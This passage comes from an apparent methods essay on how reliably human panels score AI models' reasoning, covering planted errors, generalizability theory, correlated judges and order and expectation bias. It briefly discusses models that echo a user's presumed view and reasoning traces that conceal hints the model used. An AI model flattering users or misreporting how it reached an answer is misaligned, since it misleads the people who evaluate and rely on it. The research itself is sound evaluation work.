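| Hard medical questions, whole answers | 44% | 34% |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 82% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 90% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar, by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about code | 92% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | – | 26% |

The clinicians missed more than half of the flawed medical answers, even though each was checking a single answer, not following a conversation. The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and clinicians often disagreed about them. The surgical result looks much better partly because it comes from a majority vote of three clinicians on sentences that two earlier reviewers had agreed about. Both results are about medicine, so a single detection rate for "experts" would be meaningless.

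The bottom row matters most for a panel on philosophy. When an argument about a program reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, two programmers rarely named the same fault, and usually only one of them found any. Philosophers who already accept a model's conclusion may be just as likely to overlook a bad step in the argument for it. An evaluator should therefore plant errors in arguments for conclusions the judges already accept.

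Experts also miss many planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal read a manuscript with eight deliberate weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model judge's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

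Most of the other 2026 work tests models as reviewers, with widely varying results. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71 while the worst caught 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used astrophysics and machine learning papers, the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while two open-weight reviewers found almost nothing. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught only 27% of the errors in 115 papers. It had noted some of the errors it missed in its working log but left them out of the final review.

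Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. That is a bad sign for philosophy, where the worst fault in an argument is often an objection it never considers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that text a model inserts into a paper can read unnaturally, so planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot.

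To test a panel, an evaluator could take several sound answers and write a second version of each with one step broken. Some of the flaws would be slight and others serious, and some would be made by removing a necessary qualification. Half of the judges would score the sound version and half the broken one, and they would swap for the next answer. If the broken versions score no lower, the scores don't depend on whether the argument works. The judges need to score sound versions too, because a judge who finds fault with everything would catch every planted error. Lay judges could take the same test, which would show whether expertise helps. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write flawed science solutions that would fool non-experts, but they didn't test the solutions on non-experts.

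For a live session, the evaluator could instruct a model to present the broken argument and defend it. This would also show whether follow-up questions help judges find the error or let the model persuade them that the argument is sound.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

A panel could pass all of these tests and still be scoring an argument that played no part in producing the model's answer. In the court study, GPT-5.4 generated an average of between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, more than it displayed. OpenAI's summary of the hidden reasoning was empty in half of the cases where the model was given no advice on how to reason. Raina and colleagues scored only the displayed assessment and compared the hidden reasoning to a student's rough notes or a court's private deliberations.

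*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. One is to ask for the answer without reasoning, or to replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Another is to insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote.

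Researchers can also put a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, though it used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

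Papers disagree about how model size affects faithfulness. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence that larger models are less faithful, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that they are generally more faithful.

If what matters is whether the model needs to reason to reach its answer, a familiar moral question may be one of the worst cases, because the model can probably give a verdict without working anything out. Most of this research is also about reasoning traces. The displayed reasoning is one step further removed from how the model reached its answer, since the model may write it after the trace has reached a conclusion.

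The panel's scores can still be right as scores of an argument, since an objection can succeed wherever it came from. People also make up reasons afterwards, and Karvetski and colleagues note that their forecasters may have done this. That could explain part of the weak link with accuracy, because a good rationale is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate if the forecaster reached it in some other way.

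The scores are misleading when someone uses them to infer how the model works. To test that inference, the evaluator has to change the question. In the Aunt Dahlia argument, Model B said that the hidden "ought" was in the premise that all her beliefs are true. A judge could change that premise to "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs about the weather are true". This removes the hidden "ought", and the argument now fails because its premises don't support a conclusion about marriage. If Model B repeats its old objection, it probably never understood it. If it adapts, the judge learns that it can apply the point to a new case, but not whether the point produced its first answer.

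A follow-up like this won't reveal an influence that the model doesn't mention. If a model tends to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, it can give a good argument for either verdict, and judges who see only one session will score that argument highly. The evaluator would have to ask the question again in a fresh session, with a hint that the user holds the opposite view, and see whether the verdict changes.

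## More judges or more questions

An evaluator whose panel gives noisy scores can add judges or questions. The effect of adding judges is easier to calculate, because the calculation requires only the reliability of a single judge.

### Adding judges

As before, let M be the variance from real differences between the things scored. If E now covers all of one judge's errors, including strictness, the single-judge reliability is

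r = M / (M + E)

and the average of k judges with independent errors has a reliability of

R = M / (M + E/k)

The first equation can be rearranged to E = M(1 − r)/r. Putting that into the second equation cancels M and gives

R = 1 / [1 + (1 − r)/(kr)] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. "Independent" means that if one judge is too generous to an answer, the next judge is no more likely to be too generous to it. Judges who influence one another or share a bias will do worse than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the extra judges are as good as the original ones.

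If a single judge's reliability is 0.33, as in the earlier example, the average of eight judges has a reliability just under 0.80, and nine judges are enough to pass 0.80. The 16 managers who scored a model's business advice had an average correlation of 0.158. If we treat that as their single-judge reliability, the average of all 16 has a reliability of 0.75, and it would take 22 managers to pass 0.80.

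Each further gain in reliability takes more judges than the last. The formula can also be written as R/(1 − R) = k × r/(1 − r). The left side is 4 when R is 0.80 and 9 when R is 0.90, so moving from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 2.25 times as many judges. At a single-judge reliability of 0.33, that means 19 judges instead of nine.

Examiners often use 0.80 as the minimum reliability for exams with serious consequences. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, a study of an exam for intensive-care doctors, argues that such a minimum should apply to the combined result of the two oral parts, because candidates pass or fail on their total. Likewise, an evaluator who publishes one average per model should calculate the reliability of that average, not of the scores for each answer.

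### What the formula leaves out

A model may do well on one question and badly on the next. Suppose Model A scores 8 on the Aunt Dahlia question and 4 on a question about future generations, while Model B scores 5 and 7. Both average 6. Ten more judges might confirm all four scores but couldn't show which model would do better on a third question.

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with this by splitting the variation in scores by source. The table gives made-up values for a panel.

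| Source | Variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 | Some models reason better than others overall |
| Model by question | 0.30 | A model is unusually good or bad on a particular question |
| Model by judge | 0.05 | A judge likes one model's answers more than other judges do |
| Remainder | 0.40 | A judge misreads one answer, or scores inconsistently |

If the judges all score the same answer, the second row includes luck in what the model wrote. The evaluator would have to ask the question again in a fresh session to separate that luck from a real strength. The table omits question difficulty and judge strictness. When every model faces the same questions and judges, these shift every model's average equally and don't affect the ranking.

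These numbers show how badly the Spearman–Brown formula can mislead someone who tests a panel on a single question. Two judges who score the same answers share the first two components, 0.40 out of a total of 0.85, so their single-judge reliability appears to be 0.47. The formula then gives 0.84 for six judges. That is correct as the reliability of scores for those particular answers. But if the evaluator wants to know which model reasons better in general, the 0.30 counts as error, and adding judges doesn't reduce it. The reliability is then

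0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05/6 + 0.40/6) = 0.21

### Twenty-four ratings per model

Suppose the evaluator can afford 24 ratings of each model. With q questions and the same j judges throughout, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the reliability as

G = model / [model + (model by question)/q + (model by judge)/j + remainder/(q × j)]

More questions average out a model's lucky and unlucky topics, and more judges average out individual judges' preferences for particular models. Every additional rating also helps average out the remaining error. With four questions and six judges, the three error terms are 0.30/4 = 0.075, 0.05/6 = 0.008 and 0.40/24 = 0.017. They total 0.100, so the reliability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.100), or 0.50.

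The table repeats the calculation for other ways of dividing the ratings. Its last column is the chance that the better of two randomly chosen models gets the higher average, assuming the true scores and the errors are normally distributed.

| Questions | Judges | Question error | Judge error | Remainder | Total error | Reliability | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 75% |
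| 8 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.071 | 0.59 | 78% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.60 | 78% |
| 24 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 24 | 24, one per question | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.76 | 84% |

In the first four rows, adding questions helps until the panel gets so small that one judge's favourites noticeably affect the scores. The design in the last row avoids this trade-off with the same number of ratings. A different judge scores all the models on each question, so the evaluator divides all three sources of error by 24: (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.40)/24 = 0.031.

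The last design is impractical if the evaluator can't find 24 qualified people, or if each judge needs a long briefing to score a single question. Each answer also gets only one score, so the evaluator can't measure agreement or notice a careless judge. An evaluator with only three judges can get part of the benefit by giving each judge eight different questions. The error is then 0.30/24 + 0.05/3 + 0.40/24 = 0.046, and the reliability is 0.69. If all three judges score the same eight questions, the reliability is 0.59. Each judge scores eight questions either way, but the models have to answer 24 questions in the first case and only eight in the second.

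A fixed panel also limits reliability, however many questions the evaluator asks. With one judge, the model-by-judge error stays at 0.05, so reliability can't exceed 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. With two judges, it approaches 0.80 but never passes it. Three judges reach 0.80 after 52 questions, or 156 ratings per model. With a new judge for every question, 30 ratings are enough. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same kind of limit for panels of model judges, which can't reach the target by adding questions if they have too few judges.

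That paper also had one model judge score the answers to 71 open-ended questions, and kept the 38 questions that separated the systems best. This judge wasn't on the panel that later scored the answers, so the panel's quirks didn't affect the choice. A panel on philosophy could drop questions that every model answers equally well. But the scores would then describe the models on questions chosen to separate them, and the gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

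These results depend on the variance components. If the values for model by question and model by judge were swapped, four questions with six judges would give a reliability of 0.56, and 24 questions with one judge would give 0.24. An evaluator therefore needs a pilot in which several judges score several models on several questions. Generalizability theorists call the pilot a *G-study* and the calculation for future designs a *D-study*.

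The pilot can't be very small. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used essays by 30 people on two tasks of each type, with two human raters and seven AI raters. Two raters are enough to calculate how much raters differ, but the estimate will be rough, because another pair could differ much more or much less.

Results from model judges may not carry over to people either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that one or two factors usually caused most of the variance in automated evaluations, and the choice of judge was most often one of them. This would favour adding judges, unlike the values in the example. No study covered here has estimated these variance components for people scoring a model's philosophy live.

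### Oral examinations

Medical schools and colleges have faced the same choice for decades, because an oral exam also has a few examiners and a few cases. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review, reports that exams needed 6 to 10 cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies a reliability of 0.29 to 0.40 for one case or examiner. A single rating in the 24-rating example has a reliability of only 0.12 (0.10/0.85), so a panel like that would need many more ratings than these exams did.

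The phrase "cases or examiners" leaves open the main decision, which is how many of each to add. Ten examiners who watch a doctor discuss one case learn little about how that doctor would handle another. Using ten cases with a new examiner for each varies both, as in the last row of the table.

Agreement between examiners doesn't show whether an exam has enough cases. *Inter examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations* analysed the marks of 773 pairs of examiners in a British psychiatry exam. Kappa was 0.4 to 0.5 for the exact marks and 0.8 for pass or fail. The higher figure suggests that examiners rarely disagreed about whether someone passed, but it doesn't show whether the candidate would have passed with a different patient.

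A dispute about the exam for British general practitioners shows how easy it is to overcount evidence. Candidates go through 12 consultations, and an examiner gives each one three scores, for diagnosis, treatment and relating to others. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that critics say the Royal College of General Practitioners treated these as 36 independent scores instead of 12. They say this overstated the exam's reliability and lowered the pass mark by the equivalent of two or three marks, so some candidates passed who should have failed.

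In an invented example, scores from the same consultation correlate at 0.5, because they share a case and an examiner, while scores from different consultations correlate at 0.1. Treating the 36 scores as independent gives a reliability of 0.83. Averaging each consultation's three scores first, and then treating the 12 averages as independent, gives 0.68. A panel that scores every answer on five qualities could make the same mistake by treating the five scores as if they came from five questions.

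### Studies of items and raters

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they pay people to label data. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice with a fixed budget of ratings, using patterns from real datasets on topics such as toxic comments and offensive language. In each simulation, one model gave labels in the same proportions as people and another gave distorted ones. The paper then tested which numbers of items and raters detected the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

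The best combination of items and raters depended on the measure. *Accuracy* compares a model's most common label for an item with people's most common label. For toxic comments, the smallest budget that worked for accuracy was 2,500 ratings, and one rater per comment was best. *Total variation* compares the full shares of each label, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". The smallest budget that worked for it was 1,000 ratings, and 120 raters per comment was best, which covers only about eight comments.

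In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this by advising evaluators to add items when the goal is to match the majority and raters when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. They add that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That advice is too general for a panel that only wants to rank models. In four of the five real datasets, the accuracy metric worked best with one or two raters per item. Even for total variation on toxic comments, the confidence interval was narrowest with five raters, not 120.

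Much as in the accuracy case, a panel that ranks models by their average scores needs many questions and doesn't need to know how opinions on each answer are distributed. To find out whether an argument divides people, an evaluator needs several judges for it. Two judges with opposite intuitions about poverty and freedom could have shown that people disagree, but not how common each view is.

Pandita and colleagues didn't check their simulation's results on newly collected ratings, which their lab couldn't afford. They also drew each rating separately, so no simulated rater had habits that carried over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added such habits and found that evaluators needed a larger budget and more raters. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and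 from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. Generalizability theory predicts this, because a rater's habits don't average out when the same rater scores more items.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used this kind of calculation to plan a study in which crowd workers helped test explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. The researchers estimated the error for different combinations of raters and inputs, and found that one or two raters per input was best for most budgets. They chose two raters and 90 inputs per neuron. Their task was much simpler than judging an argument, so a philosophy panel may need more judges per question. Still, the result suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume three or five judges is the right number.

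### Averages over several traces

The clearest evidence on averaging scores of models' reasoning comes from a chemistry benchmark in *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026). Ten models each had to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a simulated reaction. They could propose five experiments, one at a time, and after each one they saw how well every mechanism fitted the results.

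Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 traces of the models' reasoning, six per model, on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. One score was for *predictive reasoning*, or whether the model predicted how its experiment would turn out under each mechanism. A trace got 1 for a vague prediction, such as a faster reaction, and 2 for predictions specific to each mechanism.

The two experts' scores for predictive reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.65 on single traces. When Kuroki and colleagues averaged the scores over each model's six traces, the correlation rose to 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1. If we treat the six traces like six judges, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.92. An evaluator who only wants to rank models can therefore tolerate a lot of disagreement about individual answers.

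But averaging didn't help with the other quality, *discriminative experiment design*, which is whether the proposed experiment tested the difference the model had identified. The correlation was 0.73 on single traces and 0.60 on model averages. With only ten models, the interval for the second figure runs from −0.26 to 0.91, which is too wide to show that agreement fell.

A fall in agreement would make sense if the models were of similar quality. Averaging removes differences between individual traces, including those that both experts noticed, and would then leave mostly noise and each expert's preference for particular models. Many of the traces were good. Both model judges gave full marks for experiment design to 21 of the 48 traces that neither of them had written, and the experts gave those 21 an average of 1.95 out of 2.

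The 0.94 also doesn't measure how reliable the ranking would be on new problems. Both experts read the same six traces per model, so both would give a high average to a model whose sample happened to be unusually good. An evaluator could check for this by comparing one expert's average for three of a model's traces with the other expert's average for the remaining three.

Reliable average scores don't show that higher-scoring reasoning leads to better results. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to follow explicit reasoning steps, model judges gave all nine higher scores for predictive reasoning. But the models' success at identifying mechanisms changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero.

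### Correcting for strict judges

The 24-rating example assumed that all models had the same judges. If they don't, differences in strictness can change the ranking, and the usual reliability figures may not reveal this. *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* had three kinds of assessor score the communication skills of 32 trainee doctors. Specialists in the trainees' own field gave an average of 49.2, other faculty gave 53.7 and the actors who played the patients gave 65.2. Reliability was nearly the same for all three groups, between 0.75 and 0.78. A trainee scored only by actors would have had about a 16-point advantage over one scored only by specialists.

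The simplest solution is a *crossed design*, in which every judge scores every model on the same questions. If there are too many models for that, the evaluator can correct the scores afterwards, as long as some judges scored the same answers.

Suppose Judge 1 gives Model X a 7 and Model Y an 8, and Judge 2 gives Model Y a 6 and Model Z a 7. All three models average 7, but Judge 2 scored Model Y two points lower than Judge 1 did. If Judge 2 is consistently two points stricter, Judge 1 would have given Model Z a 9, and the scores for X, Y and Z on Judge 1's scale are 7, 8 and 9.

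The common shortcut of subtracting each judge's own average works less well here. It ranks the models correctly but halves the gaps between them, because it treats the weaker pair of models and the stronger pair as equally good. The shortcut is safer if the evaluator randomly assigns many answers to each judge.

Correcting through Model Y has its own weakness, since it depends on one shared answer. If Judge 2 just disliked that answer and isn't strict in general, the correction wrongly adds two points to Model Z's score. Judges should have several answers in common, from different models.

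A *many-facet Rasch model* makes this kind of correction for all the judges at once. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one for summaries scored from 1 to 5 on several qualities:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

P(c) is the probability that the summary gets score c, and P(c + 1) is the probability that it gets the next score up. θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the judge and δ is how hard it is to score well on that quality. τ is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one. In a panel's version, θ would be the model's reasoning ability, and δ could be the difficulty of the question.

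Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0 and τ is 0.5 for the step from 3 to 4. For a strict judge with ρ = 0.5, the right side is 0.5, so a 4 is 1.65 times as likely as a 3. For a lenient judge with ρ = −0.5, the right side is 1.5, so a 4 is 4.5 times as likely as a 3. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores together, so a 4 from the strict judge counts for more than a 4 from the lenient one. The evaluator then ranks the models by θ.

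The standard version assumes that a judge's strictness is fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that most such models give a judge the same strictness for everyone they score and ignore the order of scoring. A judge who is harsh only to Model A breaks the first assumption, and one who gets stricter over the afternoon breaks the second. Extended versions can allow for some of these patterns, but they have more parameters to estimate and so need more scores. Evaluators can offset some of the drift without collecting more scores by varying the order in which judges see the models.

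The number of scores from each judge matters too. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that when the total number of comparisons was small, spreding them over more judges could make the ranking worse. Its method summarises each judge's comparisons before combining them, and a summary of very few comparisons is noisy. This problem doesn't apply to using a new judge for each of 24 questions if every judge scores all the models, because the scores can then be averaged without estimating each judge's strictness. If each judge sees only some of the models, a smaller panel whose judges score more of the same answers is safer.

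## Judges who influence one another or share a bias

If judges tend to make the same errors, each extra judge helps less than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, and in a large panel extra judges hardly help.

### The effective number of judges

Let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors and ρ the correlation between two judges' errors. The sum of k judges' errors has a variance of kσ² from the individual judges plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of their average:

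σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With ρ = 0.3, the average of five judges has an error variance of 0.44σ², which makes them equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges (1/0.44). In general, k judges are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 when ρ is 0.3.

| Judges | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
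|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and that every pair of judges is equally correlated. It covers errors that vary from answer to answer, but not general strictness.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the same formula to nine language models as judges. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models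 were likewise worth only 3.51 independent judges.

Kohli also estimates that ten of the human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate is crude because Kohli drew labels from the pooled totals and treated the annotators as interchangeable. Philosophers' scores for arguments could be more or less correlated than this, and the 0.3 in the example is only illustrative.

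An evaluator can't find ρ from agreement alone, because shared errors increase agreement. Suppose the real differences between answers have a variance of 1 and each judge's errors have a variance of 2.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges' scores | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Apparent reliability of five judges | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Actual reliability of five judges | 0.71 | 0.53 |

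The second row is calculated from the first with the Spearman–Brown formula. The panel with correlated errors looks more reliable than the other panel but is less reliable. An evaluator can detect this by planting errors and checking whether the judges were wrong about the same answers.

### Where shared errors come from

Judges can pick up errors from each other. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) cites an experiment in which 23 certified Flemish gymnastics judges scored 30 videotaped vaults in panels of up to five. The marks varied less in panels whose members learned each other's marks after every vault, and this continued in the second half of the experiment, when the judges no longer got this feedback. They had probably treated their colleagues' marks as information about how to score, rather than only trying not to stand out. The experiment did not show that the marks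 became more accurate.

In a live session, a judge's question can influence the other judges in the same way a score can. If a respected philosopher on the panel asks Model A, "Are you sure about the first premise?", the other judges learn where to look for a mistake. That may help them find a real flaw, or make them suspicious of a premise that is fine.

Judges can also share an error without communicating, because they all watched the same session. If Model A gives its worst answer in months, every judge will score it low. Those scores may all be right for that answer, but it would be an error to treat the answer as typical of the model.

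Finally, judges can have the same taste. Three philosophers with similar training might all prefer short arguments with numbered premises, and underrate a model that reasons through examples. Keeping them apart and running more sessions wouldn't help, because they would bring the same preference to each session. The evaluator would have to recruit judges with other tastes. Choosing people from different universities may not be enough. In Kohli's study, the two models in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different developers.

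### Panel interviews and separate interviews

*Employment Interview Reliability*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, combined 125 reliability coefficients from a total sample of 32,428. The average agreement between interviewers was 0.74 when they met the candidate together as a panel and 0.44 when each met the candidate alone.

The meta-analysis distinguishes three sources of error. A candidate may answer a particular question unusually well or badly, may be having a good or bad day, and may impress one interviewer more than another. Interviewers on a panel hear the same answers on the same day, so only the third source makes them disagree. Interviewers who meet the candidate separately can disagree for all three reasons.

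We can use the two averages for a rough calculation. If the total variance of one interviewer's scores is 1, then 0.44 comes from differences between candidates that persist from one interview to another, 0.30 belongs to the particular interview, and 0.26 to the individual interviewer. Three interviewers on a panel share the 0.30, so the reliability of their average is

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.30 + 0.26/3) = 0.53

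Putting the panel's 0.74 into the Spearman–Brown formula would give 0.90 instead. Three separate interviews would have a reliability of 0.70, and two would have 0.61. The reliability of a single panel interview can't exceed 0.44/0.74, or 0.59, however many interviewers it has, so it can't match even two separate interviews.

This calculation treats the whole gap between 0.74 and 0.44 as an effect of sharing the interview. Some of the gap may come from interviewers influencing each other, and the two averages come from different sets of studies. The 0.44 also reflects more than merit, since interviewers who all like confident candidates will agree even in separate interviews. Still, 0.74 is not the reliability of an interview as a measure of the candidate.

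Separate sessions are easier to arrange with a model than with a job candidate, because each one can be a fresh conversation. An evaluator with six judges could split them into two sessions of three. Agreement within each group would show how similarly the judges score the same answers, and the difference between the groups' averages would give some idea of how much the session matters. Each judge would spend no more time than in one joint session.

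### Strictness and favouritism in gymnastics

Gymnastics judges score live, like a panel scoring a model's reasoning, but they have a much more detailed rulebook. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) analyses marks for how well gymnasts executed their routines at 21 competitions, including the 2016 Olympics. Each judge gives a mark from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1.

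In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of a judge's error was about 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 but 0.09 for one worth 9.5. Most judges' general strictness or leniency moved their marks by less than 0.02 points, but for some it reached 0.2, which is more than the typical error on a very good routine.

Men's artistic judges also overscored gymnasts from their own country by about half the typical judging error, and by about two thirds of it for the best gymnasts in finals. For a routine worth 9.0, half the typical error is about 0.07 points. Some judges had a bias two or three times the typical error. Heiniger and Mercier found no such favouritism in acrobatics and trampoline.

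Heiniger and Mercier found that judges' bias towards compatriots changed who won a medal in only one artistic gymnastics final. They credit the sport's governing body, which tries to keep judges from scoring compatriots in finals, and a scoring system that discards the highest and lowest marks. A panel scoring a model's reasoning could also limit the effect of extreme scores by using the median. If two judges give an answer 5 and 6, and a third gives it 10 because it defends a theory that judge favours, the median is 6 and the average is 7.

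The median doesn't help if most of the panel has the same favourite theory. The gymnastics study can't detect this kind of bias, because it uses the panel's median mark to estimate what the routine deserved. If every judge overrated a famous gymnast by 0.2, the median would also be 0.2 too high, and the study would not count this as error.

Judges may also react to the favouritism they expect from each other. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025), a review of research on several sports, describes judges who reinforce a colleague's bias and judges who try to cancel it out. It finds that the usual remedies have limited effect and often create new problems. A larger panel is more likely to include a compatriot of a competitor, and anonymous marks can make bias harder to detect. An evaluator who hides the judges' names from the public should therefore keep a record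 of who gave which score.

### The order of performances

Judges can also score a performance differently because of when they see it. In the Queen Elisabeth Competition for piano and violin, where a draw decides the order, musicians who play later have tended to rank higher. Mercier and Heiniger cite an experiment in gymnastics with a similar result, and an analysis of the 2004 Olympics in which judges scored a gymnast more generously when the previous gymnast had performed well.

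More recent gymnastics results are less clear. In *Start order and medal outcomes*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) studied 580 appearances in men's finals at Olympic Games and World Championships. Across the six events, starting position had no significant correlation with final rank. Only the pommel horse showed a significant difference in medals between the two halves of the starting order. Gymnasts in the first half won a medal 27% of the time, and those in the second half 47% (p = 0.043). With six events, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would show a difference this significant by luck.

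The study doesn't rule out an order effect, though. For floor exercise, the 95% interval runs from a 15% fall to a 21% rise in the odds of a medal for each later starting position.

In Olympic synchronised diving, scores fell as the competition went on. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* suggests this is because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes. An evaluator who always leaves the hardest philosophy questions until last would also struggle to tell whether scores fell because the judges were tired or harsher, or because the answers were worse.

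Essays are somewhat like the model reasoning that a panel scores. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment in which college students gave mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. The paper's own analysis found the opposite, that scores moved towards the preceding essay's score. An evaluator therefore can't assume the effect's direction and subtract a fixed correction.

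A random order prevents the evaluator from favouring one model on purpose, but all the judges at a live session still see the same order. If they overrate Model B because it came after a terrible answer from Model A, averaging their scores won't remove the error. Using two groups of judges, one that sees Model A first and one that sees Model B first, can partly cancel the effect.

### Expectations about a model

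Judges who know which model they are scoring may expect more of it because they have heard that it is the best in the world. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how such expectations affect ordinary users. Each of 162 people read a description of one of six GPT or Claude models, then used that model to generate an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. The description was accurate, made the model look better than it was, or made it look worse.

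People who had read the flattering description initially rated the model's intelligence 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who had read the unflattering one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The quality of their finished work depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no significant effect.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in people's ratings on two measures, one of usefulness and ease of use and the other of intelligence. The quality of a person's work had almost no relationship with the change in the usefulness and ease-of-use rating (a standardised coefficient of −0.01) and a weak, non-significant one with the change in the intelligence rating (0.11). Whether the model had met the person's expectations was a much better predictor of both, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 respectively.

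Part of this contrast may come from the measurements. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. A measure of quality this noisy will correlate only weakly with anything else. The ratings and the reports about expectations also came from the same people in the same session, so a good mood could have raised both.

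The study's participants rated their general impression of a model and weren't asked whether a particular argument worked, so the study doesn't show that philosophers with a rubric would be equally easy to influence. But a philosopher who expects a famous model to be right might well read an unclear sentence more charitably. Hiding the model's name takes almost no effort, so an evaluator doesn't need proof that experts have this bias to do it.

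### Persuasive models

A model could also mislead the whole panel by arguing persuasively for something false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, although four were world champions and all had paid time to prepare.

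In this study, experts and the AI tried to persuade online survey participants, so the result doesn't show that AI can persuade experts. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who were relatively well informed about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who were less informed (7.0 points). Someone who has studied an argument for years may be harder still to persuade, but the study didn't test this.

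Changing someone's mind about a policy is different from getting a high score for an argument. A good judge can find a conclusion more plausible after a conversation and still notice that one of the arguments for it was bad.

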